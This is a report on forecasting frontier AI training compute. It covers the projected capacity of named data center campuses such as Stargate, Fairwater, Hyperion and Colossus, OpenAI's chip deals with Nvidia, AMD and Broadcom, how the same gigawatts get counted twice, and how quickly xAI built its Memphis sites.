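Satellite images can show when workers cleared the land, finished a roof or installed generators. Forecasters have to estimate future dates using rules of thumb, which differ from site to site.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes that a building at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, usually opens five months after its roof is complete. For two recent buildings, it adds four months because the cooling units were unfinished. It dates the last 14 buildings to March 2028 by adding a year and ten months to May 2026, because the first 16 took that long from a similar stage of construction. The May starting point is doubtful because it relies on foundations being visible then, but Epoch AI's entry for June 3 describes the same land as bare.

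Projections for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin rely on an even earlier stage of construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, projects that the last nine buildings will open in May 2028, because workers were levelling the ground for them in May 2026 and an average build takes two years. The nine buildings account for two-thirds of the campus's projected power.

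Company dates tend to be earlier because they refer to a different event. Vantage promised to hand the first building at Shackelford to its tenant in late 2026. A Texas state filing lists February 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI, allowing six months for installation, expects the building to operate from August 2027. A forecaster who used Vantage's date would count the capacity about eight months early.

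Some figures for current capacity are also partly projections. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* put the Ohio campus at 471 MW of IT power, using an infrared drone video from August in which roof vents glowed on four large tents but not on two others. It projected 676 MW for November 30, when two gas power plants were expected to be fully running. By the end of November the database listed 676 MW as current, so the increase may reflect only that the projected date had passed. The October increase at New Carlisle, from 910 to 1,037 MW, also came from the rule about roofs, and the latest satellite image used for it was from June.

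For record-setting sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its opening dates to be correct to within three months and 80% of its compute estimates to be correct to within a factor of 1.3. For other sites, the margins are six months and a factor of 1.5. Future openings are less certain, and Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early completion.

### The main campuses

Stargate is the largest group of named sites. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced five more American locations, which brought the announced total to nearly 7 GW, toward a goal of 10 GW and $500 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. Epoch AI checked each site in April 2026 and found construction or land clearing at all seven, but only Abilene was operating, with about 0.6 GW (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). The sites are planned to total over 9 GW of facility power by 2029.

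| Stargate site | Planned facility power (April 2026) | Projected completion (April 2026) | IT power in later updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2026 | 824 MW operating (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q4 2028 | 1,400 MW by November 2028 (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2028 | 1,750 MW in 2028 (November 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q4 2028 | |
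| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q4 2028 | |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2028 | |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | unknown | |

The tracked total is higher than the earlier headline figure partly because Epoch AI converted every site to facility power, while companies had reported some sites in IT power. For the Shackelford campus, Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power, Epoch AI estimates 2.0 GW for the whole facility, and Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 GW of gross power capacity. The site has no public plans to connect to the grid, so the highest figure probably includes spare generation. All three figures can be right, but only the 1.4 GW can be used directly to calculate the number of chips.

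Five other campuses are large enough to matter for a forecast of the biggest run.

| Campus (chip owner) | Headline capacity | Current IT power | Projected IT power | Projected compute | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | | 369 MW (July 2026) | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million H100e | Q2 2028 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW (November 2026) | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million H100e | Q1 2028 |
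| Hyperion (Meta) | 5 GW | 0 MW (September 2026) | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million H100e | Q1 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.5 GW | 1,246 MW (November 2026) | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million H100e | Q1 2027 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 GW | 676 MW (November 2026) | 1,022 MW | 1.2 million H100e | Q3 2028 |

Epoch AI's ranking of November 6, 2026 still listed the same projected power for the first four, and the figure for Prometheus is from October. The completion date for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, as updated in August. By late November, Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site in operation.

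Sherwood News, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Amazon's 30 buildings in Indiana would use up to 2.2 GW. Economy Middle East described Prometheus as a 1 GW supercluster. The 1.5 GW figure for Colossus 2 is the power xAI plans for its Memphis computing, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

Power is a poor guide to which of these sites can train the largest model. New Carlisle will have more power than Hyperion but less than half the compute, because Epoch AI expects Amazon to fill the last buildings there with its own Trainium3 chips, while the projection for Hyperion assumes far more compute per watt.

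### Why a 5 GW headline becomes 1.6 GW

Hyperion, in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, has the widest gap between announced and projected capacity. Meta says the cluster will have "a 5-gigawatt capacity once complete". Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in September 2026, projects 1,632 MW of IT power for the first quarter of 2028.

Part of the difference comes from units. If Meta's 5 GW is facility power, it corresponds to about 4.2 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, the usual peak for a hyperscaler. The projection is 39% of that. The evidence for the site's size, which points to roughly 2 GW, explains most of the remaining gap. The American grid operator MISO plans for 1.8 GW of load at the site, the ratings agency S&P Global describes a 2.064 GW campus, and three gas turbines planned for backup will have a total capacity of 2.262 GW. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that Meta will reach 5 GW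 at Holly Ridge alone.

Meta's wording also gives no completion date and allows for buildings elsewhere, so a 5 GW cluster might be finished in the 2030s or consist of several linked sites. Project names often cover more than one place. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Amazon's Project Rainier was spread across three states and had a million Trainium2 chips. The same month, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were in Indiana. A forecaster who assigned all of Rainier to New Carlisle, Indiana, would have counted about twice the compute that was there.

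The 1,632 MW figure isn't fully independent of Meta either, because Epoch AI took the first phase's opening date from a Meta blog post and assumed that all the capacity would arrive then. By April 2026, the first two buildings had finished roofs and much of their cooling. The rule Epoch AI uses at New Carlisle would have had them open well before 2028, so it evidently gave more weight to Meta's date.

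Hyperion's gap is unusual. At New Carlisle, 1,925 MW of IT power comes to about 2.3 GW of facility power, slightly above the headline figure. Prometheus is also projected to reach its 1 GW, although the last part depends on a power plant due in 2028. Headline figures for a defined set of buildings have so far matched the tracked projections well. Hyperion's figure is an eventual ambition, so a forecast for 2030 should discount it much more heavily.

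Epoch AI's projections for the campuses it tracks also need a discount, because some have later been cut substantially. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would reach 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, from four buildings of about a gigawatt each, and warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. Microsoft then redesigned the site, replacing the later buildings with nine others. Within a year the projection had fallen about 18%, to about 2.7 GW (2,263 MW of IT power), and the date had moved to May 2028. Epoch AI had also expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to set the record for computing capacity in late 2027. In October 2026 it cut that campus's projected compute by nearly 40%, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e, mainly because it now expects older chips in part of the campus.

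### From named campuses to training FLOP

Several analysts have converted site lists into training FLOP. For example, in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov expected the Abilene campus to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, each performing 2.5e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Together they would perform 1.1e21 operations per second, which he estimated is enough to pre-train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. That would take 42 days at peak speed, or about 105 days at 40% utilization.

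Nesov's hardware estimate has held up. Epoch AI counts just over 400,000 GPUs at Abilene after the last two buildings opened in November 2026. His 4e27 FLOP is close to the 3e27 that the campus would yield in 100 days at 16-bit speed and 35% utilization. But he calculated what the campus could train, and OpenAI has so far used much less of it for a single model. It trained GPT-6 Astra on only a quarter as many GPUs as the campus has. That run used roughly 1.5e27 operations at 8-bit speed, or about 0.75e27 at 16-bit speed, a fifth of Nesov's figure.

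Nesov compared Abilene with earlier training systems. GPT-4's system, in 2022, had about 24,000 chips and performed 7.2e18 operations per second. Compute per system grew about 160-fold over the four years to Abilene, or 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves only about 1.39-fold a year, so the cost of a frontier system must rise about 2.6-fold a year to keep that pace. Nesov put the cost of the 100,000-chip systems of 2024 at $4 to 5 billion, which implies about $30 billion in 2026 and $170 to 210 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of $31 billion for Abilene fits that trend, but its estimate of $86 billion for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028 is about half the trend figure or less.

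Nesov argues that growth will slow after 2028, and the named sites suggest that a slowdown may come a little sooner. At 100 days and 35% utilization, a million H100e produce about 6e27 FLOP at 8-bit speed. Using the entire campus for a single model would then give:

- about 2.7e28 FLOP at Fairwater Wisconsin and 2.5e28 at Hyperion in the first half of 2028
- about 2.2e28 at Shackelford at the end of 2028
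- about 1.1e28 at Colossus 2 in 2027, and a similar amount at New Carlisle in 2028

Fairwater's figure is 4.4 times Abilene's, and Fairwater comes about a year and a half later, so the largest campus's capacity would grow about 2.7-fold a year. That is slower than both Nesov's historical rate and the fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs. Larger sites missing from the list could close the gap, as could a developer that gave more of its campus to one run. If a single run took a quarter of Fairwater, as GPT-6 Astra did at Abilene, it would use only 7e27 FLOP, less than all of Colossus 2 could do a year earlier.

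Adding sites together gives a higher upper limit on training compute, but requires the stronger assumption that they all train one model. Epoch AI calculated that the seven Stargate sites will have about 20 million H100e, roughly as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Using all of them to train one model for 100 days would produce about 1.2e29 FLOP. To do that, OpenAI would have to link sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio and stop serving its customers from any of them. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Linking Abilene and Shackelford, which are 20 km apart, would be much easier. The database lists them separately, in line with its rule of thumb that buildings of one data center are less than 10 km apart. Together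 they would have 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2028, slightly more than Fairwater Wisconsin.

### Forecasts from developers' own capacity plans

Another approach starts from the total capacity a developer says it will have, wherever the chips are. OpenAI has disclosed year-end capacity of 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100e, using the specifications of Nvidia's main chips and an assumed mix of generations. It also cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

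Epoch AI read this as 12 GW by the end of 2027, which requires 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with threefold in each of the previous two years. A reading of 10 GW would require 2.3-fold growth, and 15 GW would require 2.8-fold. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, on or ahead of the path to 12 GW. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips do more per watt, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026.

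This can give a rough estimate of a single run's compute. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will have about 27 million H100e at the end of 2027. GPT-6 Astra used about 250,000 H100e when OpenAI probably had between 2.4 and 3.4 million, so the run took 7 to 10% of its compute. The same share at the start of 2028 would be 1.9 to 2.7 million H100e, which would produce 1.1e28 to 1.6e28 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization. Training compute growing fourfold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025 would reach about 1.6e28 FLOP by then. The company plan therefore supports the trend, if OpenAI carries it out.

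The site list gives some reason to doubt the timing. By the end of 2027, Abilene will be complete and three of Shackelford's ten buildings should be open, for a total of about 1.8 GW of facility power. Most of the other Stargate sites should be finished only at the end of 2028, although some of their buildings will open earlier. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's campuses and rents from other cloud companies, and the database misses many smaller sites. Even so, 12 GW is more than half the combined facility power of all companies' 99 tracked sites in November 2026. The 12 GW figure is an internal forecast that OpenAI hopes to reach, and nobody outside the company has yet identified the sites for most of it.

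Company plans can also conflict with one another. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. Long before that, other buyers would have to give up chips, or chip production would have to speed up. Epoch AI calculated that if the leaders could grow only as fast as the industry, fourfold annual growth would require AI capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this possible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Extending a company's plan from 2027 to 2030 therefore assumes much more about the economy than the plan itself does.

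### Why the list is thin after 2028

Nearly every large campus in the tables finishes in 2028. This reflects the database's rules more than the industry's plans. Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction hasn't started, which limits most of its future coverage to two or three years. Its June 2026 dataset runs to 2030, but Epoch AI believes the dataset captures the largest sites only from 2024 to 2028.

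A list compiled under the same rules in January 2025 would have left out Colossus 2, which was the largest operating AI data center in the world by November 2026. Workers began clearing its land in February 2025. Likewise, a campus that opens in early 2030 may not break ground until early 2028.

The list is therefore more useful as a minimum for 2030 than as a prediction. If every tracked site opens as planned by the end of 2028, nobody builds a larger one, and a developer uses all of Fairwater Wisconsin for a single run of 8.6 months at 35% utilization, that run would use about 7e28 FLOP, a third of the 2e29 that trend forecasts give for 2030. A run of 2e29 FLOP with the same length and utilization would need about 13 million H100e, nearly three times what Fairwater will have. Better chips could replace Fairwater's by then, but most of the difference would have to come from new campuses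 or from linking several existing ones.

Evidence about new campuses for 2029 and 2030 currently consists of leases, chip deals and statements of intent, including OpenAI's 10 GW lease with SB Energy. SB Energy is also building the Milam County site, which Epoch AI projects will reach 1.2 GW by the end of 2028. Forecasters can use satellite images to check the company's progress there long before construction is visible at the 10 GW campus.

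## The Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom deals and the problem of double counting

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced its three largest chip supply deals within three weeks, for at least 10 GW of systems from Nvidia, 6 GW from AMD and 10 GW from Broadcom. None of the deals specified which buildings would house the chips.

### What the companies agreed

| | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline capacity | at least 10 GW | 6 GW | 10 GW |
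| Legal form | letter of intent | signed agreement with a share warrant | term sheet for the finished racks |
| First delivery | second half of 2026 | second half of 2026 | second half of 2026 |
| End date | none | none announced | end of 2029 |
| Trigger for payment or investment | Nvidia invests as each gigawatt enters use | OpenAI earns AMD shares as it buys chips | OpenAI places orders |
| If a party withdraws | no penalty before a final contract | OpenAI loses the shares it has not yet earned | little at stake before OpenAI places orders |

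The Nvidia deal was the loosest. OpenAI (2025) announced it as a letter of intent, under which Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as OpenAI deploys Nvidia's systems. Kumar, in *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*, reports that the money would come in ten instalments of $10 billion. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* estimates that 10 GW of these systems cost $300 to 325 billion, so Nvidia's investment would have covered about a third of the cost. The two companies expected to settle the details within weeks. In the investor version of the announcement, NVIDIA (2025) listed both its intent to invest and the deployment schedule among statements that "are not guarantees of future performance".

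AMD is rewarding OpenAI for buying its chips with a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in tranches that depend on how many chips it buys and on AMD's share price, according to Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a Swedish report on AMD's quarterly filing. At the November 2026 share price of about $540, all the shares would be worth about $86 billion, or $14 billion for each gigawatt. That is nearly half of The Next Platform's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, so OpenAI has a strong reason to complete its purchases. The incentive would weaken in a market crash, when OpenAI would also find it hardest to pay for the chips.

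Broadcom is developing a chip with OpenAI and will deliver it in finished racks with Broadcom networking equipment. When the companies announced the 10 GW deal, Broadcom executive Charlie Kawwas said that Broadcom had not yet received a $10 billion purchase order from OpenAI. The Next Platform found his statement ambiguous, but it valued the whole deal at $160 to 200 billion over four years. OpenAI's firm orders at the time therefore probably covered only a small part of the 10 GW.

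### Nvidia dropped the investment but kept the customer

The Nvidia letter never became a contract. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December 2025 that the companies "still haven't completed a definitive agreement" (Roytburg 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn't signed*). Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that the investment might not happen. By January 2026 the plan was on hold, and in February the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia would instead buy a stake of up to $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round.

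The smaller investment did not oblige OpenAI to buy Nvidia chips, according to Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Reuters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a $100 billion investment was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was about to go public.

The planned investment shrank by 70% and was no longer tied to gigawatts, but OpenAI's demand for Nvidia chips did not fall with it. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW of Nvidia compute through 2030. A forecaster who had removed the 10 GW from their forecast in February would have underestimated how much Nvidia compute OpenAI still planned to buy.

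The two numbers cover somewhat different things, however. The letter of intent described new systems that OpenAI would buy directly. The 12 GW also includes existing commitments and planned ones that may not be binding. It probably includes chips that cloud companies buy and rent to OpenAI, since Kress said in December that OpenAI's purchases still went through partners such as Microsoft and Oracle.

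The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. In June, Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) forecast shipments to OpenAI in the fall. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a Vera Rubin system running OpenAI workloads in July, but that was a rack of 72 GPUs in Nvidia's laboratory. A gigawatt would supply about 5,000 such racks, based on the power per GPU that Nvidia gives for its newest campus.

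It is also unclear where the Rubin chips would go. Abilene has Blackwell chips, and Shackelford is not expected to open before August 2027. The first gigawatt of Rubin will probably slip into 2027 unless other cloud companies house most of it.

### The Ohio campus

Much of Nvidia's 12 GW now has a specific site. The 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased from SB Energy in August 2026 is PORTS-Pike, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The 10 GW is the generating capacity that SB Energy and its investor SoftBank plan to build, which would support 8 GW of IT power, according to NVIDIA (2026). OpenAI's lease covers the 8 GW. Nvidia has promised financial support for the first 4.25 GW and has an option on the other 3.75 GW.

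OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028, supplied mostly through existing power lines, and expects construction to continue until 2032. The 20-year lease commits OpenAI to less than the headline suggests, because it pays only when completed capacity becomes available. Everything after the first 800 MW needs new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

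Nvidia's support covers part of the lease and power payments and includes a promise about the site's residual value. It takes effect in phases as buildings open between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia could owe as much as $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). An earlier proposal was for $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the news. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, thought investors' objections probably explained the smaller commitment. The second half of the campus has a tenant but not yet the same backing, so a forecaster should give it less weight than the first half.

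At the density Epoch AI projects for the last buildings at Shackelford, about 3,000 H100e per megawatt, the first phase's 4.25 GW would hold nearly 13 million H100e. That is enough for the 2e29 FLOP run that trend forecasts give for 2030, but only if OpenAI gave the entire phase to one model and all of it was open when the run began. If the last buildings open during 2030, a run that finishes that year can't make full use of them.

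### AMD and Broadcom deliveries so far

In July 2026 AMD said that Helios, the server system for its newest AI chips, was in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). In November it recorded a charge of about $1.1 billion for the warrants held by OpenAI and by Meta, which has a similar deal, because shipments under the two agreements were beginning to increase. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* also reported that AMD would give more guidance in 2027 on when the two customers could meet the conditions for using their warrants, so OpenAI had evidently not met them yet.

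AMD's revenue limits how much it can have shipped. Its data center division took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, from all customers and products. A gigawatt of hardware would cost $16 billion even at the bottom of The Next Platform's range for Broadcom's cheaper systems. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, an increase of $3.6 billion. Even if the whole increase came from OpenAI's chips, they would amount to less than a quarter of a gigawatt. Deliveries began roughly on time, but the first full gigawatt will probably not be in place before 2027.

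Broadcom and OpenAI unveiled their chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It took only nine months to develop, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). The companies designed it for inference, meaning running finished models, so it may be of little use for pre-training. It could still generate the attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning, and it could free up Nvidia chips for training by serving customers in their place. But a training forecast shouldn't count Broadcom's 10 GW the same way as 10 GW of Nvidia GPUs.

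Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in September 2026 that he saw a path for OpenAI to deploy more than 5 GW of the next version of Jalapeño in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*. That would put more than half of the 10 GW scheduled for late 2026 through the end of 2029 into a single year.

Broadcom is still arranging more than $50 billion in financing for the chip, according to The Business Times' *Broadcom plans US$50 billion financing for OpenAI chips, WSJ says*. At The Next Platform's prices, $50 billion would buy 2.5 to 3 GW. That financing alone would leave most of the deal unfunded, though OpenAI may have other sources of money.

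### A ledger of OpenAI's gigawatts

The ledger below separates OpenAI's chip orders, cloud contracts, sites and spending pledges, and marks which entries may overlap.

| Entry | Headline capacity | May be the same gigawatts as |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip orders** | | |
| Nvidia (replaces the 10 GW letter) | about 12 GW through 2030 | Oracle's contract, the Stargate sites, PORTS-Pike |
| AMD | 6 GW | Stargate sites, Georgia, or buildings not yet named |
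| Broadcom | 10 GW | Stargate sites, Georgia, or buildings not yet named |
| **Cloud contracts** | | |
| Oracle | up to 4.5 GW | Stargate sites, Nvidia's chips |
| **Sites** | | |
| Seven US Stargate sites | over 9 GW facility power | Oracle's contract, Nvidia's chips |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8 GW IT power | Nvidia's chips (the first 4.25 GW) |
| OpenAI's project in Georgia | 3.2 GW | any chip order |
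| **Spending pledges** | | |
| Stargate's original goal | 10 GW and $500 billion | the Stargate sites and Oracle's contract |
| Nvidia's support for PORTS-Pike | up to $105 billion | PORTS-Pike (the first 4.25 GW) |

The gigawatt figures in the table add up to about 63 GW. A smaller total of more than 30 GW circulated in late 2025, combining 26 GW from the three chip deals with Oracle's 4.5 GW. Both totals add chips to the sites that will house them, so they can count the same capacity twice. Since a working gigawatt needs both chips and a site, it is better to total the chip orders and the sites separately and use the smaller result.

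Chip orders come to 28 GW, counting Nvidia's at the August 2026 figure. To compare the Stargate total with the other sites, it can be divided by a peak PUE of 1.4, which gives about 6.4 GW of IT power. With 8 GW in Ohio and at most 3.2 GW in Georgia, the named sites total just under 18 GW. PORTS-Pike won't be complete until 2032, so the 2030 total is closer to 14 GW, assuming its first phase opens on schedule and the Georgia project is finished by then. The chip companies did not always specify whether they meant IT or facility power. Even if all 28 GW is facility power, the chips need about 20 GW of IT power, which is still more than the named sites will have.

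Oracle's contract is the clearest overlap. Besides Abilene, Oracle is OpenAI's cloud provider at four Stargate sites (Shackelford, Doña Ana, Port Washington and Saline Township), and the contract's 4.5 GW probably covers those four. Epoch AI expects them to have 6.9 GW of facility power in total, or about 4.9 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, which is close to the size of the contract. The same gigawatt can therefore be counted in Oracle's contract, in Stargate's original goal and, where the chips are Nvidia's, in Nvidia's total.

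The Nvidia commitments alone could fill almost all the capacity on the list. Nvidia's figures imply that the 12 GW includes the first phase in Ohio, because taking up the option on the remaining 3.75 GW would raise the total to about 16 GW. Excluding that first phase leaves 7.75 GW of Nvidia chips to place, more than the 6.4 GW or so that all seven Stargate sites can hold.

AMD's and Broadcom's chips are harder to match to specific sites. OpenAI has agreed that PORTS-Pike, the largest campus on the list, will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. Abilene already has Nvidia chips, and Shackelford will probably get them. If Nvidia gets none of the space at the five other Stargate sites and the Georgia project, those sites could together hold about 8 GW, half of the 16 GW that AMD and Broadcom are due to deliver. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, whose buildings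 could take some of the chips. But nobody has publicly identified buildings for much of the 16 GW, so the orders could arrive late or end up smaller.

There was an early hint of double counting in October 2025. When OpenAI had deals with only Nvidia and AMD, industry talk was that it wanted about 17 GW in total over the next few years, according to The Next Platform. A week later, the Broadcom deal brought the sum to 26 GW. OpenAI may have raised its ambitions, or it may have lined up more suppliers than it needed so that they would compete for its orders, a common way to get better prices.

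Dollar pledges cause similar confusion. Nvidia's $30 billion stake, its $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy and its support for the lease in Ohio are different kinds of financial commitment, and none of them adds a gigawatt to the chip orders or the sites. Lilly also mentions separate talks about Nvidia helping OpenAI finance up to $350 billion of chips over the life of the Ohio project, but Nvidia already counts those chips in its 12 GW.

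Chips also wear out or become outdated, so a site may hold several generations of them over a 20-year lease. Nvidia expects to sell about 1.5 million GPUs per generation for the first phase in Ohio. Adding up chip orders over a long enough period would therefore count the same hall two or three times. The problem is small for 2030, since most of the buildings won't open until 2028 or later.

### One campus with several users

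Double counting also happens when one company rents all or part of another's campus. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e, along with part of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in 2025.

The lease of Colossus 1 moves computing capacity from xAI to Anthropic without creating any. At the end of 2025, xAI had about 600,000 to 700,000 H100e and Anthropic probably had at least a million, for a combined total of about 1.65 million. Colossus 1 raises Anthropic's total to 1.3 million. A forecaster who added this to xAI's old total would get 1.95 million, an overestimate of 18%. Counting the rented part of Colossus 2 twice would make the overestimate larger.

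Epoch AI avoids double counting by counting the compute that each developer uses, whoever owns it. But OpenAI's disclosed capacity probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, and including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%. Counting by owner instead risks counting chips twice, because Microsoft's total already includes the chips it rents to OpenAI.

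The size of the largest training run depends more on who uses the chips than on who owns them. For example, xAI can't train on the part of Colossus 2 that it has rented out. Anthropic could in principle use all of Colossus 1 to train one model, but it would then have to serve the customers who use those chips from other hardware. In 100 days at 35% utilization, 300,000 H100e would perform about 1.8e27 FLOP, slightly more than the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

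Anthropic's chip purchases raise the same issue on a larger scale. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy another 5 GW of TPUs in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Anthropic also signed a multi-gigawatt expansion with Google in April 2026, and Broadcom and Google may well be describing some of the same chips.

Broadcom's own totals probably overlap too. It expects to sell about 32 GW of computing through the start of 2028, roughly half of it to Anthropic, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. Anthropic's share is close to the 15 GW in Tan's forecast. Broadcom also has a financing platform for more than 20 GW, intended for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028. The platform pays for chips that Broadcom sells, so that capacity is probably included in the 32 GW.

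The legal commitments are smaller than these forecasts. Anthropic disclosed $161 billion of signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom in its IPO prospectus. If Anthropic's chips cost about as much per gigawatt as The Next Platform estimated for OpenAI's, the leases would cover 8 to 10 GW.

### Which deals add capacity

Some of the deals add capacity beyond the others. AMD's and Broadcom's chips are physically different from Nvidia's, and analysts quoted by Business Standard believe Nvidia still sells every AI chip it can make. If chip supply is limiting OpenAI, each new supplier brings it capacity that Nvidia could not have delivered. Tan said Broadcom had already secured the wafers, memory and other parts to meet its 2027 and 2028 targets. The suppliers compete for some of the same packaging and memory, so the world's total capacity grows by less than the sum of their plans, but OpenAI's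 share could still grow.

OpenAI's commitments to Nvidia also rose from 10 to 12 GW after it signed with AMD and Broadcom, although the new figure includes purchases that the letter left out. If the deals had been substitutes, one would expect the Nvidia figure to fall as AMD and Broadcom took over part of the work.

In December 2025 Nvidia expected to sell about $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin systems over 2025 and 2026, and Roytburg also reported that Kress said this included nothing from the new agreement with OpenAI. The $500 billion would have included chips that OpenAI was already getting through Microsoft and Oracle, so a direct purchase would have added to them. The argument is weaker for later years, because a company that starts to buy directly may rent less from its cloud providers, and OpenAI had told Nvidia that it wanted to "go direct".

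The total also doesn't require implausible growth. To get from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 28 GW at the end of 2030, OpenAI's capacity would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year, much slower than its recent threefold growth. At that pace it would have about 5.6 GW at the end of 2027, less than half of the 12 GW that its internal forecast implies. On this reading, the chip deals imply slower growth than OpenAI plans, and the missing buildings are ones it hasn't announced yet.

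Cost is a reason to doubt this. Nvidia values its opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030, and the Broadcom deal might cost $160 to 200 billion. Together they come to about $150 to 160 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, not counting AMD's chips, the buildings or the electricity. By comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026. Cloud companies and lenders can pay for the chips first and collect from OpenAI over several years, but OpenAI's revenue would still have to grow severalfold to cover the payments. Kumar, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that revenue had been roughly tripling each year, along with OpenAI's access to computing power.

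When OpenAI gives up a gigawatt, its own total falls, but another developer may still be able to train on that capacity. Nvidia expects to lease PORTS-Pike to another company if OpenAI does not use it. Nvidia has an interest in saying so because it is guaranteeing part of the rent, but Colossus 1 shows that a new user can quickly take over an unwanted campus. Signed orders are therefore the better guide to how much compute OpenAI will have in 2030, but whether the buildings exist and have power matters more for the largest training run any company could carry out.

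## How quickly Colossus and Colossus 2 were built

xAI's two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, are the best-known evidence that a company can build data centers and get power to them quickly. Both are operating, and satellite images and company filings show when most of the steps took place.

### What the 122 days cover

xAI had the first cluster of Colossus running after 122 days in a converted factory, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing. The factory was a disused Electrolux plant in a Memphis industrial park. The satellite record broadly agrees with this. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the first sign of work is a new road on April 24, 2024. About 25,000 H100e were running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, which is 131 days after the road appeared.

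The sources are harder to reconcile on the doubling of the site to 200,000 GPUs. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, repeats the company's figure of a further 92 days. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. Both can be right if xAI started counting some weeks after the first phase opened, but a forecaster who added 92 days to the first phase's 122 would get a date about 12 weeks too early.

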